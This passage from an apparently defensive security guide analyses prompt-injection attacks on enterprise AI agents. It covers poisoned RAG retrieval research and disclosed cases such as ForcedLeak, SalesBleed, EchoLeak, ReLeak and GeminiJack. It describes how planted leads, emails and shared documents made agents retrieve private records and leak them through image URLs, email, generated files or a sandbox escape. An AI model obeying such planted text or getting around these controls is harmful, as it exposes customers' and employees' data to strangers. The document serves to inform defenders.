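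Meta says that the rule doesn't cover less serious results, such as false information in an agent's answer, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Removing property A by trusting known senders is also risky because attackers take over those senders' accounts.

Both frameworks also miss something when a company has several agents, because people normally apply them to one agent at a time. Alhindi's accounts-payable team had five agents. Only one could read suppliers' emails, and it could do nothing else except pass work to a colleague. Others could see private records and approve or make payments, but none of those could read email. Every agent satisfied the Rule of Two. The team as a whole did not, because text from an email could travel between agents in their messages and in a shared ledger. Alhindi's test for a team is:

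*the team breaks the rule if some agent is in both R(U) and R(P) and also has property C*

R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) is the equivalent set for private data. If there are only a few agents, a team can find both sets on paper by drawing an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second or write to a store that the second reads.

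Alhindi tested this path by sending the team the email from the supplier's address, which asked for a change to the supplier's bank details, and running the system 40 times. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and in 7 of them that agent changed the account. No money went to the new account during the test, because the agents had already approved the invoices with the old details, but later payments would have gone there. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with an ordinary program that extracted four fields from each invoice. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent. The rates apply only to this team, this email and one small model, but the path was visible before anyone ran the system.

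### Whether a search would return the planted record

Some agents are almost certain to read a planted record. The leads agent's query returns every new lead, and an assistant that summarises new mail reads whatever arrives. In a RAG system, however, the agent reads a planted document only if it ranks above thousands or millions of others for a question that somebody asks.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gave the first well-known evidence that a few planted texts can change a system's answers. The researchers chose questions in advance and added five texts for each to a database of 2.68 million genuine ones. Without access to the system's search component, they got the answer they wanted to 97% of the questions. The texts made false claims rather than giving the model orders, so the result is weak evidence about whether an agent would obey a planted instruction. It does show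 that a planted text can be found even in a huge database.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how often a search returned a planted instruction among its top five results. They used 11 public document collections, with up to 8.8 million documents each, and planted one text for each of 100 questions per collection. Without tailoring, a planted instruction never reached the top five in any collection. When the researchers tailored the text to the question, it did so nearly every time in most collections and usually more than 80% of the time in the hardest ones. The tailoring cost as little as $0.21 per question.

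The closeness of the match between the genuine documents and the question mattered, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. A planted text is therefore more likely to succeed when the company has no good document on the subject. The attacker also has to guess the question and know something about the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for comparison. Text tailored to one model worked well on some others, but in one case its success fell to 10%.

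Chang and colleagues then tested an email agent with ten questions about a real mailbox from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The search nearly always returned the tailored email, but the attacks' success after that varied widely. A single agent running GPT-4o sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in at least 92% of trials, but ran code to steal login keys in no more than 4%. When several agents shared the work, the theft succeeded in 72–80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so these rates don't apply to current ones, but they show that an attacker also has to get the agent to act on the email it retrieves.

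Many companies use search systems that Chang and colleagues did not test, such as hybrid search, which combines keyword matching with similarity of meaning. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, planted pairs of documents in a collection of about 68,000 security questions and answers. Search by meaning alone returned both documents in 38% of 50 attacks, and hybrid search in none. Attacks designed for both kinds of matching succeeded in 20–44% of trials on a smaller sample. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, however, every setting, including hybrid search, returned every pair. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions and so were not stealthy. They are still a risk to companies, because a planted instruction that turns up for many questions reaches more employees.

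Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results for hybrid search in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. With one planted document per question, hybrid search ranked that document in the top ten for 100% of questions in one collection and 89% in another. The attacker didn't need the question's exact wording. For longer questions, when five planted documents were based on only two of the question's words, at least one reached the top ten 40% of the time, and 90% of the time with four words. The study measured only retrieval, not what a model would do with the documents.

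Another common component is a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results before the language model sees them. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a reranker trained only on ordinary documents cut the success rate of a standard injection from 67.2% to 2.4%. A new attack designed to account for rerankers succeeded 72.2% of the time, or 63.0% when the attacker had no access to the reranker. The attacker's goal was again a wrong answer, and the tests used a small language model to generate the answers.

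Agents that search repeatedly are harder to assess. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that each further search is another chance to encounter planted text. Some agents don't use ranked search. Those in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) search the files directly for matching words, so a planted document only has to contain what the agent looks for and doesn't need to rank highly.

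For the map, it is safest to assume that a search will return a planted record if an outsider can write to the store and guess what employees ask. Guessing is often easy, because staff ask about leave, expenses and onboarding. Willison's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025) explains how ordinary questions like these brought up an outsider's email in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A store that only a few employees can write to may deserve a lower rating, but a store doesn't deserve one just because it is obscure or large.

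### Three agents at one firm

Brackwell is a fictional industrial pump maker with 200 employees and three agents. The CRM agent summarises leads and emails the results. The mail assistant answers employees' questions about their own mail and files but can't send anything. The policy-search bot answers questions about leave, expenses and benefits, and can search the web for current regulations. The table follows each path through the three lists.

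| Path | Who can write | What the agent can reach, and as whom | Exit channel | Single change that breaks the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM agent: stolen records | Anyone, through the lead form; customers, through synced support tickets | Reads and edits the whole CRM through a service account | Email to any address | Allow email only to Brackwell staff |
| CRM agent: altered records | The same people | The same service account | None needed | Make the account read-only |
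| Mail assistant | Anyone who emails an employee | Reads that employee's mail and files with the employee's own rights | Images and links in its answers | Show answers as plain text, without images or working links |
| Policy-search bot | HR staff; a benefits provider that can edit a shared folder | Reads the whole document repository, including payroll, through a service account | Web searches | Limit the account to published policies |
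| CRM agent, then mail assistant | Anyone, through the lead form | The CRM agent emails customer records to an employee, whose mail assistant reads them | Images and links in the mail assistant's answers | Show the mail assistant's answers as plain text |

None of the changes stops anyone from writing to the data. Brackwell needs leads from strangers and email from customers. Even if it removed the benefits provider's access to the folder, a thief with an HR employee's password could still edit the policies.

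Delegated identity would give Brackwell only limited protection. All of its salespeople can open the whole CRM, so an agent with a salesperson's rights could reach just as many customer records. Delegated identity would protect the payroll files when most employees use the policy-search bot, but not when the payroll manager does. Limiting the bot's account protects those files whoever asks. The employee's question could still leak through a web search, which matters if it is about sick leave.

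The last row is easy to miss because it appears only after Brackwell has fixed the first. Even when the CRM agent can email only staff, a planted lead can make it send customer records to an employee, along with instructions for the employee's mail assistant. Plain-text answers close that path too, but only while the assistant has no other way to send data out. If Brackwell later lets the assistant send replies, both paths through it reopen.

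## Learning from disclosed attacks on CRM agents

The attack on the leads agent is invented, but three security companies published real attacks much like it between September 2025 and September 2026. Each attack targeted Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building and running agents, and began with a public lead form. Two used Web-to-Lead, Salesforce's standard feature for such forms.

### ForcedLeak

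Noma Security reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The researchers put instructions in the description field of a lead form, which accepts up to 42,000 characters. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent answered and also carried out the planted instructions, which told it to look up other leads' details, such as email addresses. The data leaked when the answer loaded an image from an outside server.

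Salesforce already had a control against this. Its Content Security Policy, a list of the sites from which a web page may load content, blocked images from unapproved domains. One approved domain had expired, however, and Noma bought it for five dollars, according to an article from The Register reposted on updategamers.netlify.app (2025). The policy worked as designed, but nobody had checked that Salesforce still owned every domain on the list.

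Noma also tested whether the agent would answer questions unrelated to sales. Dataconomy reports that the agent answered one about mixing colours. The answer was harmless, but it suggests that nothing in the agent's set-up would flag an odd request in a lead.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. It is unknown whether criminals used it before the fix, and Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused it.

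### Trusted URLs

Salesforce regained the expired domain and, from 8 September 2025, enforced a control called Trusted URLs on Agentforce and its Einstein AI services. It checks web addresses in an agent's output against an allowlist and is supposed to block any that are not on it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* describes the update as mandatory. Each customer's administrators maintain the list and must add every outside domain their agents need or risk disrupting the service. An entry applies across the whole organisation, so a domain that one team adds for its own agent could also be used to leak data from all the other agents.

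The protection therefore depends partly on what customers put on the list. The security company PromptArmor advises against entries broad enough to cover sites where anyone can post content, and recommends blocking images from listed domains unless an agent has to display them. But customers may need to list such sites for ordinary work. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells customers to add their external data sources to the list and gives the example of Google Docs, where anyone with an account can publish a document.

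Notices from 14 and 25 August 2025 in Salesforce's *Security Advisories* also add human confirmation to a series of agent actions, including changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order and resetting a password. The notices don't mention ForcedLeak, and confirmation of those actions would not have stopped it, because the attack only needed the agent to read records and write an answer.

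Salesforce has not claimed that either measure solves prompt injection. The August notices present confirmation as a way to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and advise customers to require it for sensitive actions they have built themselves. In its alert about Trusted URLs, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce calls the list a "defense-in-depth control", meaning one layer among several. That description is fair, because Trusted URLs addresses one of the three weaknesses Noma had named, the gap in the Content Security Policy. The other two were poor validation of what entered the agent's context and a model that complied too readily.

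### PipeLeak

In April 2026 Capsule Security published another attack on Agentforce, which it called PipeLeak. The attack again used a form that accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in. According to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), the researchers showed that the agent could treat instructions in the form as trusted and return lead data by email.

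An allowlist of web addresses doesn't obviously restrict emails that the agent sends with its own email tool. A customer could have maintained its Trusted URLs perfectly since September 2025 and still been exposed to data leaks through email.

Security Boulevard reports that Salesforce patched the flaw. According to an article on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, apparently reposted from VentureBeat, Salesforce had not issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, the identifier security teams use to track a vulnerability across products. Customers had little official information to help them work out whether their own agents had been exposed.

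### SalesBleed

Zenity Labs reported SalesBleed to Salesforce on 1 June 2026 and disclosed it on 24 September. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how SalesBleed, like ForcedLeak, starts with a planted lead submitted through Web-to-Lead.

三村 reports that in Zenity's test environment, the part of Agentforce that handles general CRM requests could read the Accounts table as well as Leads. Accounts lists the companies a business deals with, so a form meant for new enquiries gave a stranger a route to existing customers' records. The demonstration extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity said an attacker could have used the planted text to request anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in what Zenity called a "typical" deployment includes accounts, contacts and more. Poireault gives no figures on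 how customers set their permissions.

Press accounts differ on what limited the agent's access. 三村 refers to permissions granted to the agent itself, while Antipov (2026) writes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the agent could open only what the employee using it was allowed to see. The second arrangement, delegated identity, would give a company like Brackwell little protection.

The data could leave without a click through an image in the agent's answer or through Slack, which automatically fetches linked pages to build previews. Trusted URLs should have blocked the addresses involved, but it checked some of them incorrectly. Antipov also reports that Agentforce could display a notice that security policy had blocked the content when the request carrying the data had already gone out. An employee who saw that notice would reasonably conclude that the control had worked, as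 would a security team that counted such notices as stopped attacks.

Another weakness let the agent reply in Slack discussions without approval and without clearly showing who had prompted the message. A stranger could use a planted lead to post phishing messages under the name of the company's agent, and employees have more reason to trust those than an email from outside. In August 2025, Salesforce announced that it was requiring confirmation for all of Agentforce's standard actions. The Slack reply belonged to a standard set of actions, but a year later it still ran without confirmation.

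Salesforce's repair of the address check, which Poireault dates to 18 August, solved only part of the problem, although Poireault writes that it remedied the issues. In the fuller timeline from 三村 and Antipov, tests confirmed that repair on 19 August and clear attribution of Slack messages on 20 August. The last fix, which makes risky Slack actions wait for the user's approval by default, was confirmed only on 21 September. 三村 found no CVE for SalesBleed and no sign in the public material that attackers had used it.

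Fixing Agentforce doesn't delete planted leads from a customer's CRM. Antipov points out that the record stays in the Leads table, and each new request about it could trigger its instructions. A company that finds one planted lead should therefore look for others.

### The Copilot Studio demonstrations

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, another platform for building agents, has had similar problems. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built and Microsoft had promoted on its YouTube channel. McKinsey's agent read incoming email, looked up customer details in several databases and forwarded each request to the right member of staff. Zenity's replica was simpler and was connected to Salesforce.

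An incoming email triggered this agent, so the attacker didn't have to wait for an employee to ask a question. Zenity first got the agent to email back the names of its data sources and tools. The researchers then used those names to ask for particular data. The agent sent them a file of customer contacts, then records from Salesforce, using the email tool it needed to do its job.

Zenity reports that the agent sent dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email, although its heading for this final step claims the company's entire CRM. The contacts file had about ten rows, and Zenity estimates that one email could carry around 100. An attacker could presumably send more emails, but the test did not show anyone emptying a large customer database. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers'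 reports, because so many are overhyped, but calls Zenity's sobering.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. It didn't explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added classifiers that try to recognise injected instructions, and warned that other wordings would get through. Zenity advised companies to specify which addresses may trigger an agent that reads an inbox. This is good advice for an internal agent but hard to follow in customer service, where the inbox must accept email from people the company may not know.

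Capsule's other April 2026 finding, ShareLeak, also involved Copilot Studio. The instructions entered through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and the agent sent customer data to an outside email address. Microsoft assigned the flaw CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5, and patched it. A buyer who compared the two platforms by searching for CVEs would have found this flaw but neither SalesBleed nor, at the time of Capsule's disclosure, PipeLeak, so Microsoft would have looked worse because it had documented its problem.

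### What the fixes left in place

| Attack | Way in | Way out | Vendor's change | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio replica | Email to the agent's inbox | Email | Apparently a filter for injected text | Reported 21 February 2025, fixed 24 April, published in July |
| ForcedLeak | Web-to-Lead form | Image from an expired domain | Domain regained, Trusted URLs enforced | Reported 28 July 2025, fixed by 8 September, published 25 September |
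| PipeLeak | Public lead form | Email | Patch | Published April 2026 |
| ShareLeak | SharePoint form | Email | Patch | Published April 2026 |
| SalesBleed | Web-to-Lead form | Images and Slack link previews | Address check repaired, Slack actions need approval | Reported 1 June 2026, fixed between 18 August and 21 September, published 24 September |

After ForcedLeak, Salesforce blocked the route Noma had used to extract data, but the public form still fed text to the agent, and the agent could still read other customers' records. Capsule's PipeLeak attack then bypassed the fix by sending data out by email. Zenity's SalesBleed attack exploited a mistake in the fix to send data out through images again.

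Closing exits is still useful, but this fits Willison's observation that vendors usually respond to an attack by blocking the route it used. Zenity traces the use of images as an exit to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on Bing. The technique has kept returning in other products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, where *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attacks a year after EchoLeak.

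Limiting what the agent can read would have reduced the damage in all three Agentforce attacks, however the attacker got the data out. If an agent that summarises a new lead can open only that lead, an attacker who takes control of it gets back only the text they typed into the form. A salesperson may well want the agent to check whether the lead's employer is already a customer. That requires some access to accounts, but a yes-or-no lookup would be enough and wouldn't expose deal sizes or contacts.

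Customers also have to plan for the time between a flaw being reported and being fixed. Trusted URLs took effect 42 days after Noma's report, Microsoft's 2025 fix took 62 days, and repairing the SalesBleed address check took 78. Researchers and vendors kept the details private during those weeks, which kept criminals from learning them but also left customers unaware that they might want to disconnect an agent.

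### What a demonstration proves about customers

OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents, says that the flaws Capsule found were "exploited in practice". This most likely refers to Capsule's own demonstration, and it shouldn't count as evidence that a customer lost data. The monitor labels its summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat its information as the OECD's official view. Security Boulevard reports that researchers demonstrated the attacks and that attackers "could have" carried them out. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) also presents the findings as vulnerabilities that Capsule had uncovered.

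Human editors also confuse what attackers could have done with what they did. The subheading of SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* says that Salesforce data was stolen through ForcedLeak, but the article says only that it could have been. The large thefts of Salesforce data that companies confirmed in this period involved stolen tokens, which attackers can use without an AI agent.

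A successful test in a researcher's own Salesforce or Copilot Studio environment shows that the steps of the attack work together in the real product: the form accepts the text, the agent acts on it, and the vendor's controls let the data out. Microsoft confirmed Zenity's result before paying for it, and Salesforce changed its product after both ForcedLeak and SalesBleed, so there is little reason to doubt the main findings of these reports.

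The test is much weaker evidence about any particular customer, because the researchers chose which tables the agent could read, whether Slack was connected and what the employee asked. A company that doesn't use Web-to-Lead, or whose agent never opens leads, was not exposed to ForcedLeak or SalesBleed. If a company's agent had wider permissions than the researchers' agent, an attacker could have taken more data than the researchers did. One working example also doesn't show how often the attack succeeds, since the instructions may have worked on the first try or the fiftieth.

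The companies that found these attacks all sell security products for AI agents, so a frightening demonstration is good advertising for them. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, Noma, had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform. This commercial interest probably affects which results get published and how dramatic the headlines are more than it affects the technical findings, which the vendors of the attacked agents could check. Because a security company has little reason to publicise the agents it failed to break, five published attacks can't show what share of CRM agents are vulnerable. No victim has been confirmed, but that is only weak reassurance when Salesforce won't say whether anyone abused ForcedLeak.

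## Learning from disclosed attacks through mail, shared files and document search

The attacks on CRM agents began with public forms and inboxes, and they mostly exposed customer data. An assistant for mail and documents can expose much more. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's question by searching that person's mailbox, files and chats together, and anyone who knows the person's email address can send a message to that mailbox.

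### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak a company's internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June, when Microsoft also published an advisory for CVE-2025-32711.

The attacker needed no account at the company and could write from any address. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot's search returned the email from the mailbox along with genuine documents. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email and put sensitive information from its context window into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the data out when it loaded the image. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that neither the user nor the administrators would have seen any sign of the leak.

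The attack didn't break Copilot's access rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes Aim Labs as explaining that Copilot gives users access only to their own files, though these may well contain sensitive material. This arrangement, called delegated identity, didn't stop the attack because the employee was entitled to read everything that leaked.

In the finders' own report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), Ravia writes that the attack could take the whole conversation so far, anything Copilot had fetched from mail, OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organisation. All of this was already in the context window, so the loss depended on what the employee had asked. A question about parental leave would probably have exposed little of value, while a long conversation about an acquisition could have exposed a great deal.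 Ravia overstates the result in calling it a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, since the attack copied data out of one conversation at a time and altered nothing. He also does not report how often a search returned the email or how often Copilot followed its instructions.

Four of Microsoft's protections failed. A classifier meant to detect injected instructions let the email through. A filter that removes outside links and images from Copilot's answers failed to remove the one used in this attack. The Content Security Policy, which also failed to stop ForcedLeak, allowed the request because it went to an approved Microsoft service, which passed it on. Finally, Copilot's source citations, which might have alerted the employee, left out the stranger's email.

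Aim Labs could work on one of the four layers at a time and move on once it had found a gap, and so could anyone else with access to Copilot. The layers therefore offer less protection than multiplying their individual success rates would suggest. If each one independently stopped 90% of attacks, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all four, but that figure assumes an attacker who sends emails blindly.

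Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that would have prevented the attack. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral add that the patches reportedly introduced options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Such an option keeps strangers' messages away from the assistant in those contexts, but it also makes the assistant less useful, since many questions at work are about what a customer or supplier has written.

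In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product but has no known victims. SiliconANGLE reports that Microsoft found no evidence of exploitation, and Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

As Willison pointed out, the method also had predecessors. One early case involved Slack AI, the assistant built into the workplace chat service. In August 2024 PromptArmor showed that someone with an account in a company's Slack workspace could plant a message in a public channel. Slack AI could then answer an employee's question with a link that carried data from that employee's private channels. The data leaked only if the employee clicked the link. Slack issued a patch the same month and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. With EchoLeak, the attacker needed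 no account and the employee didn't have to click on anything.

### What "LLM scope violation" means

Aim Labs coined the term *LLM scope violation* for attacks like EchoLeak, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. Ravia argues that an email from outside the company should not be able to make the model use data from inside it. His comparison with traditional software essentially describes Hardy's confused deputy.

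He wants a separate term for a practical reason. "Buffer overflow" covers a whole family of flaws, and he argues that naming one of them, the stack overflow, was important for developing a specific protection. That protection, the stack canary, is a value placed in memory that reveals when an overflow has overwritten it. "Prompt injection" is similarly broad, and it leads defenders to look for suspicious text, which is hard to recognise because ordinary business email is full of requests and instructions. "Scope violation" directs attention to whether text from outside controls what happens to internal data.

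This is probably a better thing to check, but a company can't simply forbid it. When a customer asks when an order will ship, an assistant drafting the reply has to look up internal data at an outsider's request. The customer's request differs from EchoLeak in which data the assistant uses and who receives it, so a useful check would have to consider the task and the recipient as well as the origin of the text. Ravia recommends his company's guardrail against scope violations but gives no test results for it.

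### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the same team, now called Cato AI Labs, returned to Copilot the following summer. It published Simonovich's ReLeak report on 3 December 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, explains that the report's three attacks all began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot retrieved while handling an ordinary request, even if the employee had never opened it. Copilot again acted within the employee's permissions, but the attacks differed in how they sent the data out.

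Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. Microsoft's Bing servers then forwarded the data to an outside server. EchoLeak also used a trusted Microsoft service as the relay.

**Generated files.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in OneDrive or SharePoint. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how researchers got it to save a file with a link containing confidential data. Microsoft's background processing of the file then sent the data out. Antipov reports that in tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. An employee who saw nothing wrong in the chat could therefore still lose data after closing it. The company's network monitoring would probably have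 missed it too, because the request came from Microsoft's servers and not from the employee's computer.

**The code sandbox.** Copilot can run Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. According to Antipov, Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves it. The researchers broke that isolation and sent data directly to an outside server. The flaw was first scored 7.4 out of 10 for severity, then 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) warns developers that a documented block on outbound traffic failed. For buyers, code execution likewise belongs on the exits list, even when the vendor's documentation describes it as isolated, at least until someone has tested that isolation.

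Brackwell, the fictional pump maker, planned to protect its mail assistant by showing answers as plain text. That would have stopped leaks through images, but not through files the assistant writes or code it runs. If a vendor update adds either feature, the fix becomes incomplete even though Brackwell has changed nothing.

Microsoft received Cato's reports between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Faisal gives the fix dates as 17 September for the sandbox, 11 November for generated files and 15 November for images. Microsoft again made the fixes on its own servers. Antipov notes that the code sandbox is also available to agents built with Copilot Studio, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected those agents.

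ReLeak was a research disclosure, and Cato knows of no exploitation. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) nevertheless calls it a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The subheading of Faisal's article says Microsoft reported that no customers were affected, but the text says only that Cato knows of none. A statement from Microsoft would carry more weight, because all three routes ran through systems that Microsoft operates and whose records it may be able to search. Cato can know only about its own customers and what others tell it.

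### Files that outsiders share

An attacker can get text into a company's document search by sharing a file of their own, without editing any of the company's files. Noma Security, which also found ForcedLeak, demonstrated this attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise assistant and named it GeminiJack.

SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* describes an example from Noma. An outsider shares a Google Doc about budgets with an employee, who gets no notification. When someone at the company later asks Gemini about budgets, it retrieves the document and follows the instructions planted in it, while still giving a useful answer. The instructions could also be in a calendar invitation or an email.

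Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Gemini then searched the company's mail, calendars and documents for terms the attacker had chosen and put the results into an image's address. This search made GeminiJack potentially more damaging than EchoLeak, which Ravia describes as exposing data already in the conversation. An employee's innocent question about budgets could lead Gemini to collect salary records that the employee could access.

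Administrators choose in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise can search, and it can then use those sources for every query. A customer could therefore have limited the damage by connecting fewer sources. Leaving mail unconnected, for example, would have protected the mail, although a shared document could still have exposed data from the sources that were connected.

To fix the flaw, Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search, a related search product, work with their retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the two products, so Vertex AI Search no longer uses the same language model workflows as Gemini Enterprise. This sounds like a deeper change than blocking one kind of image, but it is unclear from Infosecurity Magazine's account whether a stranger's document can still influence what Gemini does.

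Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately and that the company had dealt with it. SecurityWeek says Noma reported the flaw in May 2025, while Infosecurity Magazine says June and adds that Google confirmed receipt in August. The full fix came in the weeks before Noma published on 8 December, roughly five to seven months after the report. *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that nobody reported any actual harm, but a comment further down the same page, on a news article about the flaw, says that it caused "direct harm".

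Zenity demonstrated a similar attack through Google Drive. Its AgentFlayer research, which included the attack on the Copilot Studio replica, covered several popular enterprise platforms, including ChatGPT. OpenAI had recently added Connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's files in services such as Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub, according to Zenity Labs. Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* reports that Zenity presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference in 2025.

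According to TechSpot, an attacker could make ChatGPT leak API keys and other sensitive data from a victim's connected storage just by sharing one harmless-looking document with the victim through Google Drive. An API key is a secret that lets one program use another service, so a thief who gets one might get into systems that ChatGPT was never connected to. The company would have to replace its keys as well as delete the document, because the thief could otherwise keep using the stolen ones.

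Google Drive worked normally in this attack. It accepted a shared file and later returned it to an application the user had connected. The weakness was in how OpenAI's product handled the file, so a security review of Google Drive alone would not have found it.

The entry for shared files on the writers list therefore has to include both people with editing rights and anyone who can share a file into an employee's drive. If the company accepts files from outside accounts, almost anyone could do that.

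### SearchLeak and the limits of the category

Varonis, another security company, disclosed SearchLeak in June 2026. Taler (2026) writes that the attack could steal emails, meeting details, private files and the one-time MFA codes that people enter when they log in. Like EchoLeak, it targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot and would have caused similar losses, but the attacker planted nothing in any connected store.

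ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) explains that the victim had to click a crafted link. The instructions were in the part of the web address that fills in a search, so Copilot received them as though the victim had typed them. An attacker might send the link by email, but the attack works without Copilot reading that email.

The distinction affects which defences a company should choose. A list of who can write to each data store would not reveal SearchLeak, and finding and deleting planted records in the mailbox would not stop someone from clicking the link elsewhere. Even a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved documents might obey this one, because it arrived as the user's own request. Training staff to avoid suspicious links could help, but ThaiCERT notes that the link is hard for filters to catch because it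 led to a Microsoft domain, and people would presumably find it hard to spot too.

A click alone doesn't put an attack outside the category. Slack AI also needed one, but the instructions came from a planted message.

CoSnitch, which Varonis disclosed in August 2026, falls somewhere in between. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that it combined malicious links with "persistent memory poisoning". An assistant's memory holds notes that carry over from one conversation to the next. An attack that enters through a link can therefore leave something in that memory, so a company also has to check it after an incident.

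### The cases compared

| Case | Entry | Data in reach | Exit | User action | Time to fix | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Message in a public channel | The user's private channels | Link | Ask a question, then click | Patched August 2024 | None found by Slack |
| EchoLeak | Email | The conversation and what Copilot had retrieved | Image | Ask a question | January to May 2025 | None found by Microsoft |
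| GeminiJack | Shared document, invitation or email | Connected mail, calendars and documents | Image | Ask a question | About 5–7 months | None reported |
| AgentFlayer, Google Drive | Shared document | Connected files, including API keys | Image | Use ChatGPT with the document | Unclear | None reported |
| SearchLeak | Crafted link, no planted record | Mail, files, meetings and login codes | Image | Click | Patched by mid-June 2026 | None reported |
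| ReLeak, sandbox | Email | What the user can open | Code with network access | Ask a question | 28–50 days | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, files | Email | What the user can open | Generated file | Ask a question | 83–105 days | None known to Cato |
| ReLeak, images | Email | What the user can open | Image | Ask a question | 87–109 days | None known to Cato |

The ReLeak times are ranges because they combine each fix date with the earliest and latest dates on which Cato reported its findings.

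### Has too little improved since EchoLeak?

Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made". The repeated use of images to send data out is the best evidence for this. EchoLeak did so in 2025, and Antipov reports that SearchLeak used a channel similar to ReLeak's. *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) shows that Microsoft had patched SearchLeak by mid-June. By 20 August, Cato had reported that data could still leave in much the same way, this time without a click.

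Copilot also remained open to injected instructions. Faisal reports that Microsoft's protections against them blocked none of the three attacks, but researchers publish the attacks that work, so this is weak evidence of how often the protections fail. Antipov describes how Cato used AI agents to write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt, so Copilot must have refused some attempts. Without knowing how many, it is hard to say whether Copilot had become more resistant since 2025. The researchers may have needed automation because simple attacks no longer worked, or automation, which criminals can also use, may just have become the easiest way to search for attacks.

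Microsoft's response times improved only partly. EchoLeak took between three and five months to fix, depending on the exact days in January and May. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw in seven weeks at most, which is clearly faster. The file and image flaws took about three months or a little longer, which may be no improvement. Microsoft fixed every flaw before its details became public.

The file and sandbox routes are weaker evidence for Cato's claim, at least if progress means repairing what EchoLeak exposed. Both depended on abilities that, in Faisal's account, Copilot gained as it developed, so Microsoft could hardly have closed these routes before then. But it can be faulted for adding those abilities while a stranger's email could still steer Copilot, because they made the existing weakness more dangerous.

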